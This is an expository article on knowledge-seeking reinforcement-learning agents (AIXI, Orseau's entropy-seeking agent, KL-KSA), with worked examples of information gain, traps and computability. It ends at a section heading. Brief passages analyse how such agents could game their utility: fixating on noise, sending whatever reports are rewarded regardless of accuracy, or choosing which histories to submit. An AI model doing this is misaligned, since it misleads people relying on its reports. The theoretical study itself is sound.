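# Knowledge-seeking agents: rewarding an artificial agent for finding and reporting true information

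## The learning agent, its beliefs and the measures of information

A knowledge-seeking agent is a reinforcement-learning agent whose utility is a measure of what it learns about its environment. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. A person usually decides what earns the score, such as points in a video game. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau (2011) proposed doing without that person and described an agent whose only task is to explore its whole world in the best possible way.

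The formal definition of a knowledge-seeking agent draws mostly on universal reinforcement learning, a theory of agents that assumes as little as possible about the world they face and ignores how much computation they need.

### Actions, percepts and utility

At every step the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network. Its percepts are readings from cameras and other sensors, together with a reward from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The sequence of all actions and percepts so far is called the history.

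A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action based on the history so far. An environment, written ν, assigns probabilities to the next percept based on the history and the action just taken. When a policy interacts with an environment, the probability of an entire history is the product of the probabilities they assign to each action and percept in it.

Most practical reinforcement learning assumes that the latest percept contains everything relevant about the past, and often also that the agent can always return to where it was. The general theory drops both assumptions, so a door that closed a thousand steps ago may still matter and may never open again. For convenience, the theory still assumes, unrealistically, that the agent is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. A real robot's computer is part of the world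 too.

The agent has a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history. It chooses the policy with the highest value, which is the expected sum of future utilities, with later ones discounted so that the infinite sum stays finite. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recover ordinary reinforcement learning by setting u equal to the latest reward. One can instead compute from the history how improbable the latest percept was, or how far it shifted the agent's beliefs, and use that number as u. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to the field, calls the resulting agent a "utility agent".

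For years theorists used this substitution without a general proof that it was sound. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) gave one in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showing that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function over histories. They count Orseau's agents among the cases covered. Their proof had to handle hypotheses about the world that stop making predictions after finitely many steps. This requires choosing whether a history that breaks off represents the agent's death, which then needs its own utility, or only ignorance about what comes next.

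### Beliefs about the environment

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a model class, the set of environments that it considers possible, and gives each one a weight w(ν), its degree of belief in ν. Its overall prediction for the next percept e is the mixture, the average of all the environments' predictions by weight:

ξ(e) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e)

When e arrives, Bayes' rule changes every weight:

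w(ν) → w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e)

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

For example, an agent might face a box with a button and a lamp that flashes green or red at each press. The model class has two members. In the "fair" environment each press gives green with probability 0.5, and in the "biased" one with probability 0.9. The agent begins with a weight of 0.5 on each, so the mixture gives green a probability of 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.7. If the first press gives green, the weight of "fair" becomes 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.36, and the weight of "biased" becomes 0.5 · 0.9 / 0.7, or about 0.64. The mixture now gives red a probability of about 0.24. If the next press does give red, the weight of "fair" rises to about 0.74 and the weight of "biased" falls to about 0.26.

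Because the rule multiplies weights, a weight of zero stays at zero. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) gives "Bayes Hell" as the informal name for the situation of an agent that has wrongly ruled out the truth, and gives the usual precaution, which is to start every member of the class with a positive weight. One contrary percept removes a hypothesis for good if the environments are deterministic, meaning that each gives every percept a probability of either zero or one, but an unlikely percept only lowers the weight if they involve chance.

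None of this helps if the class does not contain the true environment. Leike assumes that it does, and calls the assumption weak for a class as large as all computable environments. It would be a strong assumption for the lamp agent, which has only two hypotheses. If the box strictly alternated green and red, the agent would become increasingly certain that the colours are random, because "fair" fits the record better than "biased" and it has no third hypothesis.

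### Entropy and KL divergence

A percept with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise: one bit if its probability was a half, two if it was a quarter. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution:

H(p) = −Σ_x p(x) · log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because heads is hardly surprising and tails, though surprising, is rare. A two-headed coin has zero entropy because its result is certain.

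The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) · log₂( p(x) / q(x) )

KL divergence is the expected number of extra bits used when outcomes are encoded with a code designed for q but p is correct. For example, a code designed for a fair coin uses one bit per toss to record the nine-in-ten coin, while the best code would use 0.47 bits on average, so the waste is 0.53 bits per toss. Recording a fair coin in a code designed for the nine-in-ten coin wastes an average of 0.74 bits per toss. Because these two values differ, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

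Both measures apply to beliefs about environments as well as to percepts. Information gain is the KL divergence from prior to posterior, which is the average extra surprise from using the old weights when the new ones are correct. The first green flash carried 0.51 bits of surprise but produced an information gain of only 0.06 bits, so most of the surprise was not information about which box the agent had. If the first flash had been red, it would have carried 1.74 bits of surprise and produced an information gain of 0.35 bits.

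### AIXI and what Orseau held against it

The best-known agent in this theory is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its model class contains every computable environment, roughly every world that a computer program could simulate. The weight of each environment at the start is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected reward across the whole class:

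AIXI = arg max_π Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds with these weights, though other agents may do better in a particular world (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as an upper limit when comparing other agents.

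One of Orseau's two complaints was about where the reward comes from. AIXI needs a "teacher" to define its tasks by handing out rewards, so Orseau argued that it is not fully autonomous. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), goes further and treats this dependence as a gap in the definition of a generally intelligent agent. A firm that wants a machine to follow its instructions will see the teacher as the whole purpose, but the objection matters to someone who wants the definition to cover what an intelligent agent would do when nobody sets it a task.

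The other complaint is that AIXI can stop exploring too early. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would, on average and in the long run, come to act as well as possible in any computable environment. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau refuted the conjecture for every fixed choice of starting weights. Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

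A pair of worlds that Lattimore and Hutter built for a related proof shows how that happens. In both worlds the agent can press "up" or "down", and "up" always gives a reward of ½. "Down" gives 0, except that in one of the worlds a long unbroken run of it unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press. Suppose the run takes up a quarter of the agent's discounted future. An agent that always presses "up" has a value of ½. An agent that makes the run gets no reward for that quarter. For the remaining three quarters it gets 1 per step if the reward unlocks, or ½ per step if it doesn't and the agent goes back to "up". If w is the weight on the unlocking world, the run has a value of ¾ · w + ⅜ · (1 − w), which exceeds ½ only when w is above one third.

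So an agent that starts with a weight of 0.3 on the unlocking world presses "up". It receives ½, as it would in either world, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is one and the weight stays at 0.3. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the agent never finds the reward even if it was there to unlock.

By its own standard the agent makes no mistake, because on its evidence the run was a bad bet. But that evidence can never improve. Leike makes the general point that such an agent learns the value of the actions it takes but not of those it doesn't, and any bias in its starting weights remains. Some researchers responded by keeping the reward and forcing the agent to explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which still ranks AIXI as the theoretical gold standard for single agents, recommends additions such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis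 at random according to its weights and acts for a while as if it were true.

Orseau instead removed the reward from AIXI. An agent whose only goal is knowledge has no conflict between exploring and collecting reward. "Exploration is exploitation", as Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Aslanides and colleagues note that, in an implementation, these agents differ from AIXI only in their utility functions. Orseau's 2011 agent earns utility from percepts to which its mixture gave a low probability. The later agent of Orseau et al., in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, earns it from information gain, so noise adds no utility. Facing the two buttons, the later agent would make the long run of "down" at any weight strictly between zero and one, because "up" would give it no information.

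### Gained, true, transmitted and worth having

A designer who wants an agent to find things out might give it the goal of maximising the information it gains and transmits. This goal conflates four things that can vary independently: how much the agent learns, whether what it learns is true, whether it passes the information on, and how valuable that information is.

Anyone who measures information in bits must still choose what to count. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine whose alarm either rings once, at a time the agent cannot predict, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between "inspection" and "play". Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display running, with random digits and colours that follow a rule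 the agent already knows. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises discounted surprise chooses play, because the display never stops producing surprising percepts, even though they reveal nothing about the alarm.

An agent can gain information while its beliefs move away from the truth, because KL divergence is positive whichever way beliefs move. If the lamp box was in fact fair, the first green flash still produced an information gain of 0.06 bits, while the agent's weight on the truth fell from 0.5 to 0.36. More presses would almost certainly correct this, since the truth is in the class, but they would not help the agent whose box alternates its colours.

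These utilities contain no term for reporting. A report is one more action in the history, so if utility depends only on the agent's own beliefs, an agent that publishes everything gets the same score as one that publishes nothing, given the same observations. The silent agent may even score higher, because reporting takes up steps that could be used for observing. Rewarding reports would change that, but it would also give the agent a reason to send whatever is rewarded, accurate or not.

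The number of bits in a piece of information does not measure its worth. A record of a thousand tosses of a fair coin holds a thousand bits, while the answer to whether a vaccine works holds one bit for someone who thinks it equally likely to work or fail.

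## Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent, for worlds without chance

Orseau designed the first knowledge-seeking agent for deterministic worlds. In such a world, a single percept that contradicts a candidate environment rules it out permanently, so the agent learns only by discarding environments.

Orseau placed the agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, a method of predicting a sequence by averaging over all the programs that could have produced it. Solomonoff induction learns from whatever data arrive and takes no actions, while AIXI acts to get reward. The knowledge-seeking agent can start from the same beliefs as AIXI, but it acts to get data that will narrow them down.

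### Utility from discarded environments

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, treat each environment as a program q with a prior weight ρ(q). A program is consistent with a history h if it outputs exactly the percepts in h when it receives the actions in h. The total prior weight of all consistent programs is ρ(h), and the agent's utility is its negative:

u(h) = −ρ(h)

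If the weights add up to one, utility starts at −1, because every program is consistent with an empty history. It rises towards zero as the agent discards programs, but never reaches it, because the true program is always consistent with the history and keeps its weight.

Suppose one of four fuses has blown and the agent considers each equally likely. Action A tests fuse 1 alone, and action B tests fuses 1 and 2 together. Each test shows without error whether there is a fault. If fuse 3 has blown, both tests will show no fault. Three environments then remain after A, giving a utility of −0.75, and two remain after B, giving a utility of −0.5.

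AIXI's weights give short programs most of the total weight. To lower ρ(h) by much, the agent needs a history that no short program reproduces. If an instrument has shown the same reading a thousand times, the very short program that always prints this reading is still consistent and keeps its full weight. Ring and Orseau describe the agent as maximising the Kolmogorov complexity of its knowledge, the length of the shortest program that accounts for it.

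### A horizon at one distant step

An agent also needs a horizon function, which sets how much each future step counts. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent counts every step up to a fixed distance m. Their knowledge-seeking agent counts only what it will know exactly m steps ahead.

The fuse example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the agent has time for two actions and could use the first to fetch a meter that identifies exactly which fuse has blown.

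| Plan | Expected utility after one action | After two actions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test B, then test A | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.875 |
| Fetch the meter, then use it | −1 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

An agent that added up utility over both steps would run the two tests because it would know something sooner, but one that counts only the second step fetches the meter and ends up knowing more.

However, the horizon moves forward with the agent, so once the agent has the meter, it again looks two steps ahead. It would know the same things by the end of those two steps whether it used the meter now or waited one step first, so the two plans tie. Ring and Orseau break ties by a fixed ordering of the actions, and if "wait" comes first, the agent waits at every step and never uses the meter. This is less of a danger with the class of all computable environments, because infinitely many of them fit any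 history and a wasted step usually leaves something else untested.

### The Square and Shannon utilities

Aslanides sets out two forms of Orseau's utility for a single percept e, written with the mixture ξ. They take their names from their expected values:

Square: u = −ξ(e), with expected value −Σ_e ξ(e)²

Shannon: u = −log₂ ξ(e), with expected value −Σ_e ξ(e) · log₂ ξ(e)

The Shannon agent's expected utility is the entropy of the next percept, a measure introduced by Claude Shannon. Both agents seek percepts to which the mixture assigns low probability, and agents of this kind are called entropy-seeking agents.

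In the fuse example, test A shows a fault with probability 0.25 and no fault with probability 0.75. Test B shows each result with probability 0.5.

| | Test A (one against three) | Test B (two against two) |
|---|---|---|
| Square | −(0.25² + 0.75²) = −0.625 | −(0.5² + 0.5²) = −0.5 |
| Shannon | 0.25 · 2 + 0.75 · 0.415 = 0.811 bits | 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1 bit |

Both agents choose B. The Square value measures how much of the weight survives a test on average, which is 62.5% for A and 50% for B.

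The Shannon values are also the expected information gains. If test A shows a fault, the weight of fuse 1 rises from a quarter to one, and the KL divergence from prior to posterior is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it shows no fault, the other three weights each rise from a quarter to a third, and the divergence is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. These two divergences match the surprises in the table.

The two measures agree because every deterministic environment gives the percept that arrived a probability of either zero or one. Bayes' rule removes the environments that gave it zero and multiplies every other weight by the same factor, 1/ξ(e). The divergence is therefore −log₂ ξ(e), which is the surprise. Leike notes that entropy-seeking and information-seeking coincide for any class of deterministic environments. They differed for the lamp box, which involved chance, and this difference makes noise attractive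 to an entropy-seeking agent.

The Square and Shannon agents differ mainly in how they treat very rare percepts. Aslanides finds that their utilities differ by roughly a constant for probabilities above a half. But when a percept's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the Square utility rises only from −0.1 to −0.001, and it cannot exceed zero. The Shannon utility rises from 3.3 bits to 10 bits and has no upper limit.

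This can lead them to choose different experiments. Imagine 100 equally likely environments and two tests. An even test divides them into two groups of 50. A lopsided test gives the same percept in 75 of them and a unique percept in each of the other 25. The Square values are −0.5 for the even test and −0.565 for the lopsided one, so the Square agent chooses the even test, which leaves fewer environments on average. The Shannon values are 1 bit and 1.97 bits, so the Shannon agent chooses the lopsided test. That test has a one-in-four chance of identifying the environment, which would yield 6.6 bits.

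Aslanides and colleagues warn that an optimal policy may not exist if the utility has no upper limit. Leike avoids this problem by giving the agent a finite horizon. With a finite number of possible percepts, the expected surprise over that horizon is finite.

Because probabilities multiply along a history, the logarithm also makes the surprise of the whole history equal to the sum of the surprises at each step. A Shannon agent that adds up its utility step by step therefore ranks plans the same way as one that looks only at the total at the end. In the fuse example, B followed by A yields 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits and the meter yields 0 + 2 = 2 bits, so the agent fetches the meter without needing the special horizon.

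### Why the agent keeps exploring

Because the agent has no reward to weigh against information, it needs no separate rule for when to explore. It still has to plan, deciding what to find out first and whether to give up a small discovery now for a larger one later. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau described this as unifying epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) with instrumental rationality (acting effectively towards a goal).

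Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state the result as follows. In every deterministic computable environment, the value of the agent's policy converges to the optimal value. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between these values to shrink to zero, while weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time does.

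As an unusual standard of comparison, Ring and Orseau define the optimal agent as one that already knows which environment is true but still gets its utility from −ρ(h). It resembles a teacher who knows the answer and picks the demonstrations that rule out the most alternatives for a student who doesn't.

A short argument shows why convergence is plausible. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1000, so ρ(h) can never fall below 1/1000. Suppose also that the agent keeps finding tests with two possible results and an expected surprise of at least 0.1 bits. The less likely result of each test must then have a probability of at least 1.3%. Whichever result occurs, the test rules out the environments that predicted the other one, which removes at least 1.3% of the remaining weight. After about 530 such tests, ρ(h) would be below 1/1000, which is impossible. So the agent must run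 out of tests this informative.

The same reasoning works for any threshold above zero and for plans of several steps. Eventually the mixture gives almost all the probability to a single outcome for every plan within the horizon, including plans the agent does not carry out. That outcome is the correct one, because the true environment still holds at least a thousandth of the weight, so the probability of a wrong outcome cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Even the agent that knows the truth then has almost nothing left to gain.

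This argument assumes that the agent carries out the plans it rates highest. The agent that always waits before using its meter does not carry them out, and it never converges, even with only four fuses to consider. A result of this kind therefore needs a condition on the horizon.

The agent can converge without identifying its environment. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can refute it, and after Tuesday the same hypothesis with a later date remains unrefuted. A short horizon can also leave the environment unidentified. In the two-button worlds where AIXI fails, a long unbroken run of "down" might unlock a reward. If the run takes longer than the agent's horizon, the agent cannot distinguish the two worlds with any plan it considers, so it has no reason to prefer one button to the other.

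### Probability that goes missing

The calculations so far are for a mixture whose probabilities for the next percept add up to one. In the class that AIXI uses, they can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter explain that no algorithm can determine which programs these are, so the theorist cannot simply filter them out.

Leike and Hutter found that the missing probability can mislead an entropy-seeking agent. In their example, an agent that cares only about the next percept chooses between two actions, α and β, and gives each of two possible environments a weight of 0.5. After α, one environment returns the percept 0 with probability 0.1 and the other returns the percept 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise the environment ends without returning a percept. After β, both environments return 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end. The agent can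 learn which environment it is in only by taking α.

| | Action α | Action β |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture's probability of percept 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Mixture's probability of percept 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Missing probability | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shannon value with ξ as it stands | 0.432 | 0.5 |
| Shannon value with ξ normalised | 1 | 0 |

With the unnormalised mixture, the agent prefers β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. The 0.5 comes entirely from the chance that no percept arrives, which is the same in both environments. Normalising the mixture, by dividing each probability by the sum of the probabilities, makes the agent rank the two actions correctly.

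Normalisation has few other drawbacks. Leike and Hutter show that the normalised version of Solomonoff's prior predicts as well as the original, and that near-optimal knowledge-seeking policies are "limit computable" when the horizon is finite. This means that a program can compute better and better approximations to such a policy, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close it has come.

But whether the repair is reasonable depends on what the missing probability stands for. If it is a real chance that the world ends, α ends the world with probability 0.9 and β with probability 0.5, yet the normalised agent still chooses α. If it only reflects hypotheses that have stopped making predictions, ignoring it is reasonable. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a chance of death.

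### What Orseau concluded about such an agent

Aslanides credits Orseau with the point that knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the model class and the prior. Whoever sets the prior no longer sets the agent's tasks but still influences what it investigates. If the agent starts with a weight of 0.7 on fuse 1 and 0.1 on each of the others, test A has a Square value of −0.58 and test B has one of −0.68. The agent now chooses A, although the fuses and the tests are the same as before.

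Orseau also warned Muehlhauser against confusing knowledge-seeking with trying to predict well. An agent whose only goal is to predict well might jump into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, because its predictions would then be perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing from the jump, because an observation that every remaining environment would produce rules none of them out. Orseau argued that the agent also cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its surroundings, because it already knows what it would put there.

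Orseau was less satisfied with how the first agent divides its attention. There was a risk that it would stare at a detuned television forever, and Orseau suggested that it might also stay too long with one source of information. Orseau expected that the successor Orseau et al. designed for worlds with chance would return from time to time to the rest of its environment, even in a deterministic world, and so would not be a "monomaniac".

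Replacing Shannon utility with information gain cannot produce that difference by itself, since the two are equal when every environment in the class is deterministic. A wider model class could, because an agent that considers chance possible can come to treat a source it fails to predict as random and stop seeking it out. Orseau's first agent has no hypotheses that involve chance, so it must take every surprise as evidence about which environment it is in.

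## The agent that counts only changes in belief, for worlds with chance

Orseau's first agent would still watch static even if some of its hypotheses involved chance. A percept can be improbable under the mixture either because the agent is unsure which environment it is in or because the environment itself is random. Aslanides and colleagues trace both causes to the terms w(ν) · ν(e), which sum to the mixture.

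The agent is unsure whether ν is the true environment when the weight w(ν) lies strictly between zero and one. The factor ν(e) is the probability of the percept e under ν, so a value strictly between zero and one means that ν leaves the percept to chance. If no environment in the class involves chance, percepts surprise the agent only because it is unsure which environment is true. But if some do, even an agent that is certain of the true environment can find each percept improbable.

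Suppose a screen shows one of eight patterns at random and the agent is certain that it does. Every look carries 3 bits of surprise, even the millionth. Orseau told Muehlhauser that one could well consider this addiction to noise a form of "self-delusion".

The information-seeking agent does not have this defect. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter published it in 2013 under the name KL-KSA. They designed it for any countable model class and any prior, but they were most interested in the class of all computable environments, including those with chance, under a prior that favours simple ones.

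### Deriving the expected information gain

Write w(ν|e) for the weight of environment ν after percept e. The information gain is then

gain(e) = Σ_ν w(ν|e) · log₂( w(ν|e) / w(ν) )

By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm is ν(e)/ξ(e), so

gain(e) = Σ_ν w(ν|e) · log₂( ν(e) / ξ(e) )

The agent must choose its action before it knows which percept will come, so it averages the gain over percepts, using the mixture's probabilities ξ(e). The product ξ(e) · w(ν|e) equals w(ν) · ν(e), again by Bayes' rule. Substituting this and summing over percepts first gives

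expected gain = Σ_ν w(ν) · Σ_e ν(e) · log₂( ν(e) / ξ(e) ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · KL(ν‖ξ)

Aslanides and colleagues credit this result to Lattimore. The expected gain of an action is therefore the average KL divergence between each environment's prediction and the mixture's. If all the environments that still have weight make the same prediction, each KL term is zero and the action is worth nothing, however random its outcome. The more their predictions differ, the more the action is worth.

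Splitting the logarithm into two parts shows the relation to the first agent:

expected gain = H(ξ) − Σ_ν w(ν) · H(ν)

The Shannon agent maximises only H(ξ), the entropy of the next percept. The information-seeking agent maximises H(ξ) minus the noise, which is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew its environment.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several kinds of intrinsic motivation, writes the same quantity as the mutual information between the agent's future percepts and the environment. Mutual information is symmetric, so the number of bits the agent expects to learn about the environment from a percept equals the number of bits by which knowing the environment would reduce its expected surprise at the percept. The paper traces this type of knowledge-seeking back to Storck and colleagues in 1995, well before it appeared in the theory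 of universal agents.

Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels, in *QKSA*, extended the agent to quantum environments by replacing the divergence with distance measures from quantum information theory. Quantum environments need an agent that counts only changes in belief, because measurements on a quantum system can be random even to someone who knows its state completely. An entropy-seeking agent would keep measuring such a system forever, even with nothing left to learn.

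### A die and two dials

An agent is in one of two equally likely environments, A or B, and has three possible actions. It can throw an eight-sided die that is fair in both environments, read a perfect dial that points left in A and right in B, or read a worn dial that points in the correct direction 75% of the time.

| Action | Entropy of the percept | Average noise | Expected information gain |
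|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the die | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Read the perfect dial | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Read the worn dial | 1 bit | 0.811 bits | 0.189 bits |

For the worn dial, the mixture gives each reading a probability of 0.5, while environment A gives "left" 0.75 and "right" 0.25. A's KL divergence from the mixture is 0.75 · log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · log₂(0.25/0.5) = 0.439 − 0.25 = 0.189 bits. B's divergence is the same by symmetry, so the weighted average is also 0.189 bits.

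The Shannon agent keeps throwing the die. It is also indifferent between the two dials, even though the perfect dial settles the question in a single reading. The information-seeking agent reads the perfect dial once, after which no action in this world has any value to it. If it has only the worn dial, its expected gains from successive readings are 0.189, 0.143 and 0.115 bits. The gains keep shrinking as its uncertainty does, and their sum approaches 1 bit.

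The agent may look at a noisy screen for a while before it leaves. In the example of the screen with eight patterns, suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.5 to static and 0.5 to the hypothesis that the patterns follow a fixed cycle that it knows. The first look then has an expected gain of 0.72 bits. A pattern other than the one the cycle predicts rules out the cycle. The screen is then static in every remaining environment, so the agent leaves.

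The same holds for noise whose odds are unknown. Suppose the agent faces a coin and spreads its belief evenly over every possible bias. The first toss has an expected gain of 0.28 bits because it is evidence about the bias. By the 101st toss, the expected gain has fallen to about 0.007 bits. If the coin turns out to be nearly fair, the Shannon agent still expects almost a full bit from each toss.

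### Two definitions that differ on a single percept

Aslanides and colleagues define the agent's utility as the decrease in the entropy of its weights, while Orseau's group used the KL divergence. Both have the same expected value, so the literature can treat them as one agent, but they can assign very different values to a single percept.

Suppose the agent is already 90% sure that the lamp box is "biased", meaning each press gives green with probability 0.9, and assigns the remaining 10% to "fair".

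| | Green flash | Red flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the mixture | 0.86 | 0.14 | |
| Weight of "fair" afterwards | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Fall in entropy | 0.149 | −0.471 | 0.062 |
| KL divergence | 0.016 | 0.344 | 0.062 |

A red flash makes the agent less sure, so the entropy of its weights rises and the utility is negative by that definition. By the KL definition, the red flash is the better result because it moves the weights much further.

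The averages match because the expected weight of "fair", in the row above them, is 0.10, the same as its current weight, although the actual weight will become either 0.06 or 0.36. A Bayesian agent cannot expect its beliefs to shift in a known direction, because if it could, it would already have shifted them. The prior therefore contributes the same amount to both averages, so an agent that plans by expected value chooses the same actions under either definition.

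The two definitions also add up differently. If the lamp box starts at equal weights and flashes green and then red, the entropy falls by 0.06 bits and then by 0.11 bits, which add up to the overall fall of 0.17 bits. The KL gains are 0.06 and 0.43 bits, which add up to 0.49, although the KL divergence between the first and last weights is only 0.17. The KL sum is larger because the weights moved one way and then back past their starting point, and the KL definition counts both movements. The difference averages out over all possible histories, but it would not if someone rewarded the agent afterwards for each change of belief and let it choose which histories to submit.

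### How much there is to learn

Expected gains over several steps add up to the expected gain of the whole sequence, just as the Shannon agent's surprises add up, so the information-seeking agent doesn't need Ring and Orseau's special horizon either. Leike and Hutter define its value over all percepts up to the end of a finite lifetime, and one can compute that value step by step.

Because the gains add, a designer can also discount them. In the fuse problem, running the two tests gains 1 bit now and half a bit one step later. Fetching the meter gains nothing now and 2 bits one step later. If each step of delay multiplies the value by γ, the plans are worth 1 + 0.5γ and 2γ, so the agent fetches the meter when γ is above two thirds. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to use the meter as soon as it has it.

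Since the entropy of the weights can't fall below zero, the agent's total expected gain over its life is at most the entropy of its prior. An agent that begins with 100 equally likely environments can expect to gain at most 6.6 bits, whatever its policy. The Shannon agent has no such limit, because it expects 3 bits from every throw of the die.

Not every prior has finite entropy. The coin of unknown bias has a continuous range of hypotheses, and the expected total grows slowly but without limit. Each fourfold increase in tosses adds about one bit. AIXI's weights, 2^(−K(ν)), also have infinite entropy, because they fall off too slowly across the enormous number of long programs. A slightly steeper penalty for complexity, such as 2^(−1.1·K(ν)), makes the total finite.

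Another limit holds even with AIXI's weights. At each step, the divergence KL(μ‖ξ) measures the agent's extra surprise from not knowing the true environment μ. The expected sum of these divergences over the agent's whole life is at most −log₂ w(μ). If the shortest program for the agent's world is 300 bits long, the expected total is at most 300 bits, however long the agent lives and whatever it does.

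### Learning what untried actions would do

That last limit applies to every Bayesian agent, including AIXI, and it covers only the actions the agent takes. An agent that always presses "up" in Lattimore and Hutter's two-button world soon predicts the results of "up" perfectly but learns nothing about "down". Orseau et al. proved that their agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

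A short argument gives the idea for a prior with finite entropy. The expected gain of an action is a weighted sum of KL terms, none of which is negative, and one of those terms belongs to the true environment. So for every action,

w(μ) · KL(μ‖ξ) ≤ expected gain of the action

Since there is a finite total to learn and the agent always follows its best plan, the value of that plan shrinks towards zero, and so does the value of every other plan. The weight on the true environment does not, because that environment keeps predicting the percepts well. So KL(μ‖ξ) must shrink for every action, tried or untried. For example, if the true environment has 1% of the weight and no available action has an expected gain above 0.0001 bits, the agent's prediction for each action is within 0.01 bits of the correct one.

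AIXI has no such guarantee because the expected information gain of the actions it rejects need not fall. An information-seeking agent stops exploring only when there is little left to learn from anything within its horizon.

The guarantee covers predictions about what would happen from the agent's present position, as far ahead as it plans. It doesn't cover parts of the world the agent can no longer reach. Like almost every result in this theory, it also depends on the true environment being in the class.

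The scope of the stronger result about optimal behaviour is less clear. Leike and Hutter attribute strong asymptotic optimality to both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent, but they state it for deterministic computable environments, where the two agents coincide. In worlds with chance, the case for the newer agent rests on the prediction result and on how that agent treats noise.

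### Traps

Orseau et al. also showed that the agent avoids actions that lead to traps, which are situations from which it can never recover. If every percept inside a trap is predictable, or random in the same way in every environment, the agent's expected gain there is zero from the moment it enters.

Noise can make the two agents behave differently. Suppose an agent must choose between a laboratory, where it could learn 5 bits, and a room that locks permanently and contains only the screen of static. The Shannon agent counts 3 bits for every look at the screen, so it locks itself in if it plans more than a few steps ahead. The information-seeking agent stays out, because it would gain nothing in the room and lose the chance to learn 5 bits in the laboratory.

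However, the agent avoids traps only because they cut off further learning. Suppose it thinks the room is equally likely to lock or not. Going in would settle the question, a gain of 1 bit. If the agent goes in first, it expects that 1 bit plus a one-in-two chance of coming back for the 5 bits in the laboratory, a total of 3.5. If it finishes in the laboratory first and then goes in, it expects 6 bits. With little discounting, it therefore leaves the room for last. It still goes in, because it has one bit left to gain and being locked in would no longer keep it from learning anything else. An agent that avoids known traps can therefore still be destroyed by investigating a possible one.

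### What it would take to compute the agent

No program can run the information-seeking agent exactly over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter measured how uncomputable it is using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how much help a computer would need beyond what any program can do. An ordinary program can solve the problems on the lowest level. The next level contains the limit computable problems, which a machine could solve exactly if it had an oracle for the halting problem, a device that always reports correctly whether a given program will ever stop. Finding a near-optimal policy for either kind of knowledge-seeking agent with a finite horizon is one of these problems.

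For exactly optimal policies, Leike and Hutter could only prove a bound one level higher, where the machine would need an oracle for the halting problem of machines that already have an oracle. They expect that nobody can lower it.

The gap arises when two actions have equal or almost equal values. A program can approximate both values increasingly well, but its estimate of which is higher may keep changing, so it never settles on a choice. An agent that tolerates a small loss can take either action once the values are close enough. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal model of an agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it. The near-optimal agent meets this standard, and so does AIXI if it is allowed the same small loss, so switching from reward to information doesn't make the agent harder to approximate at this level.

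Limit computability does not bound how long a computation takes. Researchers have to shrink the model class of such an agent before they can run it on a computer.

### Tests in a maze

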